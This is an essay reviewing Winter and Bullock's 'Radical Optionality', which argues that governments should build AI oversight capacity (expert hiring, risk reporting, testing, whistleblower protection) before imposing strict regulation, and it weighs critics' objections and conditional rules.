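Governments disagree about what AI rules should require, but *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that they should hire people before they agree. Winter and Bullock assume that AI could transform society within ten years as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them, that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and that it takes years to build an institution that can provide it.

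If all four are true, a government that waits until the danger is obvious will have to act without experts, secure ways to handle companies' data, or experience of testing models. It may then do too little, or panic and impose bad rules. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to start building the ability to regulate. They recommend:

- requiring developers to report risk information to the government
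- protecting employees who warn officials about serious dangers
- funding government tests and independent audits
- hiring more experts than current work requires, with a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies

They would spend almost without limit on this, arguing that the stakes justify paying for a measure even if it has a 95 percent chance of being useless. This argument shows that $10 million is a strangely small sum for a government that takes the possibility seriously. But it doesn't help a legislature choose between $35 million and $350 million, or between hiring testers and protecting whistleblowers, because almost any project could pass the same test. Money is also of little use to an agency that can't hire anyone with it.

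The timing argument is stronger, because an agency can't hire AI specialists in the week after a disaster, and even if it could, they would need time to learn the work. Private salaries can be many times higher than government ones, and Winter and Bullock describe both the EU and the United States as struggling to fill AI posts. Britain made recruitment from leading AI companies a performance target for its institute.

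Some critics want strict rules immediately, such as a ban on releasing a model until its developer has proved it safe. Winter and Bullock reply that governments are bad at predicting technology. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently trained the base of a leading model for less than $6 million, counting only the final training run. The example is a good reason to let an agency update definitions, but it doesn't count against every early rule, since a duty to report break-ins would not have become obsolete when training became cheaper.

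Other critics fear that a capable agency will look for reasons to regulate. Winter and Bullock acknowledge this risk but think elected politicians can control it, and point out that collecting information gives an agency little power to abuse. They also concede that flexible agencies can weaken democratic control, because officials can change rules faster than voters can respond. But they argue that an unprepared government is more likely to take drastic emergency measures, which would be even less democratic.

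They take the danger of government abuse more seriously. They leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals, citing a dispute in which the US defence department appeared to use powers meant for use against foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract. They think skilled government testing is unlikely to do similar harm. That depends on who controls the results, because a White House that received them in private could block one company's model while approving a rival's with the same fault. Publishing the standard and most of the findings would make such selective use harder.

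Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and others have proposed independent private bodies that would set standards and check companies. Winter and Bullock like the idea, but note that a competent government office would still have to license these bodies and remove bad ones. A group of companies also can't force a competitor to follow its rules.

CAISSI's record raises a difficulty that they discuss less, which is that nobody may be required to use an oversight body's findings. The centre has respected experts and access to the leading models, yet its results seem to have had little influence when the government restricted Anthropic's models. Its capacity did not give the government a prepared choice, because nobody had to listen to its experts. Good staff may also leave an agency whose findings are ignored.

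Conditional rules, which Winter and Bullock mention, could help because they take effect only when a specified event occurs. Congress could fund a testing body now and specify in the same law which test result would let the body delay a model's release. The rule would cost developers almost nothing until a model produced that result, and the experts would know before they took the job that their findings could delay a release.
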